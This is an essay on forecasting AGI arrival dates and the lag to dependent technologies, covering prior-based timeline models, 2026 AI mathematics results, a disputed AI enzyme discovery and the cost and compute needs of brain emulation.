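With a correlation of 0.8, ten forecasters provide only as much information as 1.2 independent ones. The views of the people who raised the alarm in November 2026 were probably highly correlated. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes them as a small world in which two of the most influential members, Ajeya Cotra and the OpenAI board member Paul Christiano, are married to each other. Their most influential new evidence was METR's redacted report, which most of them could not check. Cotra herself says the debate needs "a far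 greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

Forecasters also tend to respond to dramatic reports after ignoring earlier, less dramatic evidence. Zvi was surprised that METR's findings surprised so many people, including METR. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had estimated in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 that progress was at least 1.5 times as fast as before, so METR's estimate of about twice as fast was only modestly higher. He concludes that anyone who substantially revised their forecast in November had already been wrong in October. The same standard applies to evidence for later dates, so someone who revises a forecast because of METR's report should also consider the data Naam collected on real work at OpenAI and Google.

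### A forecast that ignores AI's abilities

Another way to check these forecasts is to make one without any trend in what AI can do. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, asked what someone should believe who knew only how long people had been trying to build AGI, how much effort they had put in, and that they had not yet succeeded. He began with Laplace's rule of succession. If an attempt has failed n times and nothing else is known about it, the chance that the next attempt succeeds is

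1 ÷ (n + 2)

AI research is usually said to have begun in 1956, at a workshop at Dartmouth College. If each year since then counts as one attempt to build AGI, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020. Laplace's rule of succession then gives a 1 in 66 chance of success in 2021. The chance of failing in all 16 years from 2021 through 2036 is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81, or 65/81, so the chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2036 is about 20%.

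This figure is too high, because the same rule would have given researchers in 1956 a 50% chance of success in their first year and 91% in their first ten. Davidson therefore used a more general formula:

chance that the next attempt succeeds = 1 ÷ (N + n ÷ v)

Here 1/N is the chance that the first attempt succeeds, and a larger v means failures lower the chance more slowly. Laplace's rule is the case in which N is 2 and v is 1. Davidson compared AGI with other ambitious scientific goals and with inventions that transformed work, and chose an N of about 300, though he thought anything from 100 to 1,000 was reasonable. With N at 300 and v at 1, the chance of AGI arriving in 2021 is 1 in 364, and the chance of it arriving by the end of 2036 is 4%.

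The answer also depends on what counts as an attempt. Counting the work of AI researchers instead of years gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and counting growth in compute gives 15%, because both were growing so fast that the period would include many more attempts. Davidson's weighted average was 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100, after allowing some chance that AGI is impossible. Other inputs he found plausible gave between 1% and 18% by 2036.

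*Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* explains the method, and one critic responding to it called the method useless because nobody can identify a "first attempt" or sensibly give it a probability. Davidson accepts that research isn't a series of identical attempts. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after a few decades these gave yearly chances of AGI within a factor of two of his own. The choice of N is harder to defend, because Davidson calls all his arguments for it fairly weak, and it affects the result more than any other input.

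The 8% is still useful as a starting point, because it shows how strong the evidence about AI's abilities must be to justify a higher probability. To get from 8% to 50% by 2036, a forecaster needs evidence that is 11.5 times as likely if AGI arrives by then as if it doesn't. To reach 90%, the evidence must be about 100 times as likely. Progress since 2021 could plausibly justify 50%, since someone who knew in 2021 that AGI would not arrive by 2036 would hardly have expected AI to be solving open mathematical problems by 2026. Getting to 90% is harder to justify, because AI could be this good at mathematics and code even if AGI were still 20 years away.

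### How the AI Futures dates moved

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* have changed several times since April 2025. According to thezvi's *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Kokotajlo first moved his date from 2027 to 2028 within a few months. Observer gives the group's dates after the February grading as 2029 to 2032. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates slightly earlier and said it felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later it changed them again in response to METR's report. Lifland gives his own dates from before and after the report in thezvi.

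| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2027 |
| Mid-2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | 2028 |
| End of 2025 | Kokotajlo | AGI | around 2030 |
| End of 2025 | Lifland | AI fully automates coding | mid-2032 |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | Superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 |
| Before METR's report | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | around 2030 |
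| November 2026 | Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The milestones in the table differ, so the changes are easy to misread. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained that news articles about their earlier revisions contained substantial errors. Lifland also changed his mind more during 2026 than his dates suggest. By autumn he expected a superhuman AI researcher, which is a harder milestone than automated coding, about two years earlier than he had expected automated coding at the end of 2025.

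### What large revisions imply

A coherent forecaster can't expect her probability for a fixed event to rise or fall on average. If she expected it to be higher next month, she should raise it today. Suppose she gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2028, and thinks next year's evidence will move this to either 60% or 20%. She must give the move to 60% a one in four chance, because only then is her expected probability still 30%.

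This rule applies to probabilities, not median dates. Each year without AGI rules out the earliest dates, so a forecaster can, without inconsistency, expect her median to move later for as long as AGI has not arrived. Part of Kokotajlo's drift from 2027 towards 2030 could have happened this way without any mistake on his part.

Large swings in both directions are more suspicious. If a coherent forecaster starts at probability p and the question eventually resolves, the squares of all her changes should add up, on average, to p(1 − p). If she starts at 50%, the expected total is 0.25. Suppose her probability of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027 falls from 50% to 20%, then rises to 60%. The squares of those changes are 0.09 and 0.16, which already add up to 0.25, and the final move to 0% or 100% will add more.

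Those numbers are invented, but the AI Futures dates also moved later and then earlier again. One such history may be bad luck, since the total is only an average. A forecaster who regularly exceeds it is overreacting to new evidence, and her next revision deserves less weight than she gives it.

### Combining models

A forecaster can reduce these swings by using several models and adjusting how much she trusts each one. Suppose one model gives an 80% chance of AGI before 2029, another gives 20%, and she trusts them equally. Her combined forecast is 50%. If 2029 begins without AGI, the first model had given that outcome a 20% chance and the second had given it 80%. By Bayes' rule, her trust in the second model is now

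(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

Her trust in the first model falls to 20%, so her later forecasts give it less weight. If the first model gives a 60% chance of AGI in the next three years and the second gives 20%, her new forecast is 28%. If she had still trusted them equally, it would have been 40%.

She can learn something about the two models before 2029. Suppose the first gave a 90% chance that by the end of 2027 OpenAI's agents would succeed at 80% of the four-hour tasks its researchers hand them, and the second gave 30%. If the agents fall short, the second model will have given that result a 70% chance, seven times the first model's 10%. This would shift her trust more than the absence of AGI by 2029 would.

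The same reasoning applies to the AI Futures model, which had given less than a 4% chance to the speed-up METR seemed to find. If METR is right, confidence in a rival model that had given it a 20% chance should rise at least fivefold relative to confidence in the AI Futures model. But there were few such rivals, because most other forecasters had also expected a smaller speed-up. Forecasters who expected slow progress should therefore lose more trust than the AI Futures team, even though the team revised its forecast more conspicuously.

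Combining models means averaging their probabilities rather than their dates. If one model centres on 2028 and another on 2050, the average date is 2039, which may be unlikely under both models. The combined forecast should have two peaks.

### Wide and narrow forecasts

Most of this evidence favours a wide spread of dates. Forecasters have missed in both directions, choosing a different reasonable curve can move a date by years, and forecasters who agree often rely on the same evidence. Scoring rules also penalise misplaced confidence heavily. Under the common logarithmic rule, a forecaster choosing between 60% and 90% can expect a better score from 90% only if the true chance is above about 77%.

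In *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), a written debate with Abram Demski, the AI alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues that people wrongly judge AI as they would judge a person. A person who solves hard problems can usually also come up with new ideas. An AI system may solve the same problems because it has trained on a vast amount of relevant material, and still lack whatever produces new ideas in people. If so, nobody knows how many discoveries are still needed, and a confident early date is unjustified.

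Todd reports that by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics, which weakens this argument. It doesn't refute the argument, because people had already posed those problems, and inventing a new field or a useful concept may require abilities that solving them doesn't. But Benson-Tilsen's doubt now covers less of human thought than it did in 2025.

The best argument for a narrower forecast is that a very wide one implies a confident prediction that AGI won't come soon. Someone who spreads her probability evenly over the years from 2027 to 2100 gives AGI only a 4% chance of arriving by the end of 2029. The superforecasters of 2022 may have made this mistake about the mathematics olympiad. They also gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%.

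Growth in compute will probably slow after about 2030, which makes AGI more likely to arrive in each of the next few years than in each year of the 2040s. A forecast that peaks in the next few years and has a long tail therefore fits the evidence better than one that spreads the probability evenly across years or one that puts nearly all of it on 2027.

In thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He advises against any plan that depends on AI taking longer than that, and equally against any plan that fails if it does take longer.

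## From a date for AGI to a date for a dependent technology

To date a dependent technology, a forecaster needs more than a date for AGI. She also needs the lag between AGI and the technology in working use, and the date at which people would develop the technology without AGI. The technology arrives by whichever route is faster:

technology date = the earlier of (date without AGI) and (date of AGI + lag)

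All three inputs are uncertain, so the answer is again a spread of dates.

### Combining the dates

Suppose AGI has a 30% chance of arriving in 2028, 30% in 2035 and 20% in 2050, and a 20% chance of not arriving this century. The lag is equally likely to be 5, 15 or 40 years, whenever AGI comes, and nobody can develop the technology without AGI. The technology then arrives in one of these years:

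| AGI arrives | Chance | Lag of 5 years | Lag of 15 years | Lag of 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 2033 | 2043 | 2068 |
| 2035 | 30% | 2040 | 2050 | 2075 |
| 2050 | 20% | 2055 | 2065 | 2090 |
| Not this century | 20% | – | – | – |

AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2045. The dependent technology has a 30% chance, because it arrives by then in only three cases (2033, 2040 and 2043), each with a 10% chance.

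If the middle AGI date moves from 2035 to 2030, the technology could also arrive in 2045 with the 15-year lag, which raises the chance to 40%. If the middle lag is 25 years instead of 15, the 2043 case moves to 2053 and the chance falls to 20%. The lag matters as much as the date of AGI here, though forecasters have put far more work into dating AGI.

Adding the median lag to the median date for AGI gives too early a date for the technology. The median date for AGI is 2035 and the median lag is 15 years, which add up to 2050, but the chance of having the technology by then is only 40% and doesn't pass 50% until 2065. The difference comes from the 20% chance that AGI never arrives, which the median date doesn't show.

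People might also develop the technology without AGI, which raises the chance that it arrives by 2045. If this route has a 20% chance of succeeding by then, the AGI route has a 30% chance, and the two are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. The technology then has a 44% chance of arriving. The routes are unlikely to be fully independent, though, since a missing instrument could delay both.

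The lag may also depend on when AGI arrives. Fewer robots and laboratories would be available in 2028 than in 2050, which could make the lag longer if AGI arrived in 2028. If AGI in 2028 were always followed by the 40-year lag, the technology's chance of arriving by 2045 would fall from 30% to 10%. If it were always followed by the five-year lag, perhaps because AGI that arrives so early must be improving very fast, the chance would rise to 40%.

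### What sets the lag

Some experiments take a long time no matter how intelligent the experimenter is. A laboratory mouse lives for two or three years, so a study of whether a drug lengthens its life takes about that long. AGI could choose better experiments, run many at once and replace some with simulations. It would have more trouble speeding up a long series in which each experiment depends on the result of the last, as in clinical trials.

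Machinery can add more years, because the technology may need instruments that don't exist yet and factories to build them. Part of the lag therefore depends on how quickly a robot industry could grow. Regulation adds a delay that varies by country and can shrink quickly when a government wants the technology badly enough.

Computing power can also run short, because AGI has other uses. Suppose a data centre could run 100,000 AGI workers. If its owner sells 60% of the capacity to customers and uses 30% for AI research, 10,000 workers remain for all other sciences combined. Some technologies, especially brain emulation, would also compete for the same chips.

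Finally, a technology may be physically impossible, in which case the lag is infinite. A forecaster should give this some probability unless a working example already exists in nature or in a laboratory.

A forecaster must also measure the lag between AGI and the dependent technology from the same event that her AGI forecast predicts, because a superhuman AI researcher may arrive well before AI that is good at all cognitive work.

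### The case for a century of progress in a decade

Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects the lag to be short in biology. *Dario Amodei on powerful AI* (2024), a blog post about his essay, quotes his prediction that AI will compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. He calls this the "compressed 21st century". Amodei thinks it implausible that a shortage of real-world data or slow institutions would leave better-than-human intelligence with little to add. But he thinks these limits are real, and expects their effect to vary by task and field.

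The philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar claim about technology in general in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper for Forethought. In a summary of the same name, Forethought writes that a century of technological progress is likely to happen in a decade, even on conservative assumptions. It also estimates that the cognitive labour AI supplies is growing more than twentyfold a year.

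A rough calculation shows why growth that fast would matter. To fit a century of progress into a decade, research must average ten times today's pace. Suppose that requires 100 times as much labour, because researchers duplicate each other's work and use up the easy ideas. Once AI supplied as much research labour as all the world's scientists, twentyfold annual growth would multiply that supply by 100 in about 18 months. Even threefold annual growth would do so in a little over four years.

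This argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion. According to a forum post introducing *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, the conclusion holds without a software feedback loop, even if computing power soon stops growing and algorithms improve more slowly. The argument does require AI that can meaningfully substitute for human researchers, which is easy to picture in mathematics but much harder to achieve in fields that depend on laboratory work.

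### Slow adoption and the slowest step

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to arrive much more slowly. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes their claim that transformative effects on the economy and society will take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that there are many steps between building a more capable AI and changing society, because people benefit from AI only once they deploy it. They think this would hold even for AI that improved itself, since many of the limits on what AI can do lie outside the AI system.

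Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies better to some dependent technologies than to others. A laboratory could run the first brain emulation without any other organisation changing how it works, whereas a drug against ageing does little good until doctors prescribe it. A forecast therefore has to specify whether the lag after AGI ends with the first working example or with common use. Narayanan and Kapoor give good reasons to expect a long wait between the first working example and common use, but weaker reasons to expect a long wait for the first example.

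Economists who study growth raise an objection that applies to the first example as well. However fast the rest of a process becomes, the slowest necessary step limits the whole. In its simplest form,

lag = H × (f + (1 − f) ÷ s)

H is the number of years the remaining work would take people without AGI, f is the share of that time AGI can't shorten, and s is how many times faster it makes the rest. For a technology that is 60 years away at the human pace:

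| Share AGI can't shorten | Lag if the rest goes 10 times faster | Lag if the rest goes 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 years | 7 months |
| 10% | 11 years | 7 years |
| 25% | 20 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 33 years | 30 years |

If a quarter of the work must continue at its old pace, making AGI ten times faster saves only about four years. AGI would have to speed up more than nine-tenths of the work for the whole project to take a tenth of the time.

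The economists' arithmetic is correct, but nobody knows f in advance, and AGI might reduce it by finding a route that avoids the slow step. Their objection is also compatible with a compressed century. "A century of progress" is an average across fields, and could mean several centuries of progress in mathematics and software but only twenty years in construction. A technology that needs both would still be limited by the pace of construction.

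### What AI achieved in mathematics in 2026

AI's scientific results in 2026 fit this uneven picture. The most impressive were in mathematics, where a model needs no laboratory and a computer can check the answer. In May, AI generated a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős, and in August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

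Many of these results still need checking. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with a computer-checkable proof in Lean. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and reworked 14 others, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but also expects errors, possibly serious, and worries most about the results without Lean proofs.

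Finding those errors may be slow, because some of the papers are close to unreadable. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

A Lean proof can be checked very quickly. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge released his and Claude's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day. The proof was about 17 million lines long, and no human yet fully understood it.

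On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas differ only in some plus and minus signs. There is an efficient shortcut for calculating the determinant, and Valiant conjectured that there is none for the permanent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026, *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*) considers the versions of the proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, far more certain than journals normally require.

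Lean can't confirm that a formal statement means what the accompanying paper claims. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's own documentation on this limit, which also says that no human mathematician had checked the VP ≠ VNP proof. In one case, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution didn't match the written proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but a different one from the paper's.

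A correct proof may also answer an easier question than the one people wanted answered. In October OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, exists in the mathematical sense. Proving this is part of another Millennium Prize Problem. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five physicists convened by OpenAI accepted the proof on 10 November. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem description specifically excludes this weak kind of existence unless the solver also proves further properties, which OpenAI has not done.

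The physicist Edward Witten, who helped to write that description, called the proof a very important milestone. He thinks the other half of the problem is probably far off, because the AI could build on a programme from the 1980s for the first half and nothing comparable exists for the second. His guess is a reason not to assume that AI will solve every hard problem as quickly as it solved the ones people had already made progress on.

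Even a mathematical result may not have an immediate use. *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (Root.cz, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also settled how fast large square grids of numbers can be multiplied, an operation that takes up much of the computing in AI. The schoolbook method needs about n³ steps for a grid of width n, and OpenAI claims that the best possible method needs about n^2.25. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists the faster method among the October results, so the new part is the proof that no method can do better. Neither result shows that the method saves time on grids of the size people use, which depends on how well engineers can implement it on real chips.

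### The disputed enzyme discovery

In September Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered a new enzyme system in the DNA of viruses. The company's biologists had asked Claude for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched a huge database for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 candidates and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed an unusual repeating pattern beside one of the genes. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months.

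The company hopes the system can edit genes, but it doesn't know what the sequences do. Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, called the results very interesting but preliminary, since they don't demonstrate gene editing or explain the mechanism. Doing so will take laboratory work, because no software can check claims about enzymes the way Lean checks mathematical proofs.

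The discovery may not have been new either. Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen told The Irish Times (*Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, 2026) that his group had studied the same system for four years without publishing. The group had shared key findings with Claude while using it to write code and draft papers, and he worries that Anthropic trained later models on them. Anthropic replied that it doesn't train Claude on users' transcripts and knew of no earlier published work. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the training data. OpenAI rejected a similar complaint from Alpöge and another mathematician about its Navier–Stokes solution.

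If Mestre is right, the episode is poor evidence that AI can make biological discoveries alone. If Anthropic is right, agents did weeks of searching in a day, and the slow part of the work still lies ahead. One disputed finding can't show how much slower biology will be than mathematics, but it suggests that forecasters shouldn't use AI's record on theorems to estimate how long a laboratory technology will take. For brain emulation, that record is relevant to the software but much less so to scanning tissue.

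### Two common errors

Many people give a dependent technology the same date as AGI, as if AGI were sufficient for it. In the worked example, this mistake doubles the estimated chance of having the technology by 2045, from 30% to 60%. A soluble problem can still take 40 years of work, and some problems have no solution, though people may reason that a superhuman scientist could solve any problem. If there is a 20% chance that the technology is physically impossible, the 30% falls to 24%. If there is also a 25% chance that nobody who controls AGI wants to use scarce computing power on it, the figure falls to 18%.

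Forecasters also tend to consider only scenarios in which AGI arrives and research continues. MacAskill and Moorhouse, who argue for very fast progress, list AI takeover and highly destructive technologies among the challenges it would bring. If AGI has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that stops research before the technology arrives, the original 30% falls to about 26%.

A pause could matter as much, whether it comes before AGI or after it. Suppose there is a one in four chance that governments keep AGI out of research for its first ten years. With such a pause, the technology arrives by 2045 only if AGI comes in 2028 and the lag is otherwise five years, a combination with a 10% chance. The overall chance of arrival by 2045 then falls from 30% to 25%. People could still pursue the technology without AGI during a pause, whereas a catastrophe might prevent that too.

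### Whether to work now or wait

If AGI would make a technology much easier to develop, it may seem pointless to work on it now. Writers on interstellar travel have studied a similar choice. A ship that leaves today might be overtaken by a faster one that leaves later, so nobody has a reason to go first. *Energy, incessant obsolescence, and the first interstellar missions* (2011) calls this argument the "incessant obsolescence postulate" and notes that it eventually stops being true.

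Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, worked out when it stops. If the speed of the best available ship grows at a steady rate g, then

years until arrival = w + J × e^(−gw)

Here w is how long the travellers wait and J is how long the journey would take if they left today. At first, each year of waiting shortens the journey by more than a year. The best moment to leave is when another year of waiting would save exactly one year of travel, which happens when the journey takes 1/g years.

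Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes Kennedy's result for a star six light years away. With growth of 1.4% a year, the travellers should leave in about 635 years and would arrive 145 years later. These numbers fit the formula if the 1.4% is growth in available energy, because speed rises with the square root of energy and so grows half as fast. They imply that a journey begun today would take about 12,000 years.

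| Years of waiting | Journey, in years | Years until arrival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| 400 | 740 | 1,140 |
| 635 | 145 | 780 |
| 900 | 23 | 923 |

Waiting for a faster ship saves less time once ships are already fast, because nothing can travel faster than light. *Relativistic Generalization of the Incentive Trap of Interstellar Travel* (2017) considers a probe that reaches Alpha Centauri 20 years after launch. Light takes 4.4 years to get there, so a later probe could cut the journey by at most about 16 years, and waiting longer than that would only delay arrival.

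Kennedy also warned against waiting for a breakthrough. In the closing paragraph of his paper, which Centauri Dreams quotes, he argues that overall growth comes from many sectors, so a discovery in one of them is unlikely to change its rate suddenly. People who expect AGI soon disagree, because they think AGI would speed up most sectors at once. If they are right, the best time to start some projects is after AGI. But they can't be sure of its date, and someone who waits for AGI loses far more if it never comes than if it comes late.

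Starting early also makes more sense for research than for a voyage, because a research project can adopt better tools halfway through, whereas nobody can fit a better engine to a ship that has already left. The gain from an early start depends on which part of the work comes first. Suppose a technology needs 40 years of work at the human pace, of which 10 are slow experiments that AGI can't shorten and 30 are theory and design that AGI makes ten times faster.

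| Work done over the next ten years | Total time if AGI arrives in ten years | Total time if AGI never arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23 years | Never, if people keep waiting |
| Theory and design | 22 years | 40 years |
| Slow experiments | 13 years | 40 years |

If AGI arrives on time, ten years of theory done beforehand bring the technology forward by only one year, because AGI would have done the same work in a year. Ten years of slow experiments bring it forward by the full ten, because AGI would have needed just as long to run them. Researchers can't always do the experiments first, since they may need the theory to know which ones to run. Where they can, the work most worth doing before AGI is whatever AGI would find hardest to speed up, such as following animals for years or collecting data that nobody has yet.

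## Brain emulation and simulated people

Brain emulation needs years of laboratory work, which would be hard to shorten even with AGI, and a lot of software and image analysis, which AI already speeds up. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) distinguishes an emulation, which goes through the same internal steps as a brain to produce the same outputs, from a simulation, which only has to produce the same outputs.

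*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) compares a brain emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if someone asked it about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make up an answer. An emulation would either recall the memory or report that it had none.

### Scanning, modelling and running a brain

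The first step is scanning, which usually destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the dead tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice with an electron microscope that can show single synapses. AI helps compress the images, by up to 128 times in one system, without spoiling later analysis.

The second step turns the images into a model. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the places where it has split one neuron or joined two. AI has helped most with this step. In 2018, reconstructing a fruit fly neuron took about 11 hours of human work. A later fly project cut this to 19 minutes of proofreading.

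A wiring diagram doesn't fully determine how a brain behaves. Researchers tested 23,433 pairs of worm neurons by activating one neuron and watching the other. Signals often travelled differently from what the wiring predicted, because neurons also release chemicals outside their synapses. Modellers therefore need recordings from living animals. With enough recordings, AI can adjust a model's unknown parameters until its activity matches the animal's. One group's models could predict a worm's neural activity for about 20 time steps after training on 284 worms. Reaching 180 steps, or roughly two minutes, would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

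In the third step, a computer updates every neuron and synapse many times a second and exchanges signals with a simulated body. AI contributes less directly to this step, through the chips and physics software that AI developers have paid to improve.

### Which brains researchers have mapped

The table follows Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped at the level of synapses | What the models reproduce |
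|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Complete, in several worms | Zigzag crawling towards a chemical |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | Some eye movements and responses to moving scenery |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete, in both sexes | Activity in feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the brain | Activity in parts of the cortex |
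| Human | 86 billion | 1 cubic millimetre, or less than a millionth of the brain | Large-scale signals from brain scans |

The worm C. elegans is the best example for sceptics of brain emulation. Scientists published its wiring in 1986, yet a leading model from 2024 covers 136 of its about 300 neurons and one kind of movement. This is partly because, for most of that time, nobody could record or control many of its neurons at once.

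Results for the fly are more encouraging. A 2024 model combined the wiring of more than 127,000 neurons with a simple rule for when a neuron fires, and its builders had to tune only one number. It got 91% of 164 experimental predictions right. But the model's neurons stay silent until stimulated, and it leaves out most of the chemical signals that change how circuits behave. It also has no body and can't form memories.

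Some models have as many neurons as a human brain but don't copy any particular person's brain. The largest has 86 billion neurons and ran on about 14,000 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Its builders inferred the connections from scans that average over cubes 3 millimetres wide. The Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* (2025) describes a supercomputer simulation of mouse cortex that is likewise meant for "virtual experiments" and not for reproducing a particular mouse.

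Mapping a large brain is also easier than recording from it. Researchers can image a dead brain for as long as they like, but light scatters in living tissue, so they can't see single cells more than about 1.5 millimetres deep. In mice they have recorded about a million of the brain's 70 million neurons at once. For anything larger than a fish or a fly, modellers will have to infer what neurons do from their structure and chemistry. They have a promising start, since the size of a synapse in mouse cortex predicts its strength well.

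The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* reports an estimate of three to eight years for full emulations of the zebrafish and the fly.

### What a mouse or a human would cost

Mapping one neuron cost about $16,500 in today's money for the original worm diagram and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion and a human brain $8.6 trillion. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a price of about $1 per neuron by 2030. It also gives budgets of $1 billion for a mouse brain and $100 billion for a human brain, which work out to about $14 and $1.16 per neuron. The $1 projection is optimistic for mammals, whose neurons are larger and more tangled than a young fish's.

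Most of the expense of mapping brains has been human labour. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it another $7–21 billion. Those figures are plausible. Experts spent about three and a half hours on each neuron they corrected in the human sample, and at that rate a mouse brain's 70 million neurons would take 245 million hours. A human brain would take 150 million people working full-time for a year, so it can't be mapped unless AI does almost all of the proofreading.

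AI may be close to automating enough of the proofreading needed to map a mouse brain. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the newest methods make at most a tenth as many errors of some important kinds, so proofreading small blocks of mammalian brain now costs about as much as imaging them. If this holds for a whole mouse brain, the Wellcome cost estimate falls to between $400 million and $600 million.

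Imaging is harder to speed up. Wellcome expected 20 electron microscopes to image a mouse brain in about five years, while Zanichelli and colleagues estimated that it would take 40 to 50. A human brain is about 3,000 times larger, so by the second estimate, imaging one in five years would take roughly 135,000 of the same microscopes. The raw images would fill more than 2 zettabytes, or two billion one-terabyte drives.

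Expansion microscopy might be cheaper. It swells the tissue in a gel so that ordinary light can show fine detail, and it can also label proteins that electron microscopes miss. One team imaged a million cubic micrometres of mouse cortex in six and a half hours, finely enough to trace every neuron. At that speed, about 70 microscopes would take five years to image a whole mouse brain. An AGI could design a better microscope quickly, but somebody would still have to build thousands of them and prepare the tissue.

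### Computing power by level of detail

Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was for matching the brain's abilities, not for copying a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed to copy a brain at several levels of detail. AI Impacts says participants in their workshop found three of these levels most plausible. It also gives the years in which $1 million was expected to buy enough computing, depending on which hardware trend continued.

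| Level | What the model tracks | FLOP/s | Year, on the supercomputer trend | Year, on the ordinary computer trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | When each neuron fires and how its synapses respond | 10¹⁸ | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages and currents in each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of chemicals as well | 10²⁵ | 2044 | 2087 |

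The earliest date forecast for brain emulation has already passed without one. El Capitan, a supercomputer that exceeded 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s in 2024, is in a class of machine that typically costs about $600 million. But the level of detail an emulation needs matters far more than the price of chips. Estimates in the 2008 roadmap range from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ FLOP/s depending on that level, and nobody yet knows which level is enough.

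If one AI chip performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, simulating a person's brain in real time needs 1,000 chips with a spiking network model and ten million with an electrophysiological model. A data centre with 200,000 chips could run 200 people with the first model. With the second, it could run one person at 2% of normal speed, so a day of thought would take 50 days.

This assumes that every chip works at full speed and has enough memory. If the chips run at 30% of their peak speed, the 200 people become 60. Memory may reduce the number further. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a fairly simple model of a mouse neuron needs 15 to 30 kilobytes. If human neurons need the same, a whole brain needs 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. The largest memory on a single chip in their report is 288 gigabytes, so each emulation would occupy about 4,500 to 9,000 chips, and the data centre could hold only 22 to 44 people.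 The chips also have to exchange signals constantly, and the speed of their connections has grown only 1.4-fold every two years, while the speed of their arithmetic has tripled.

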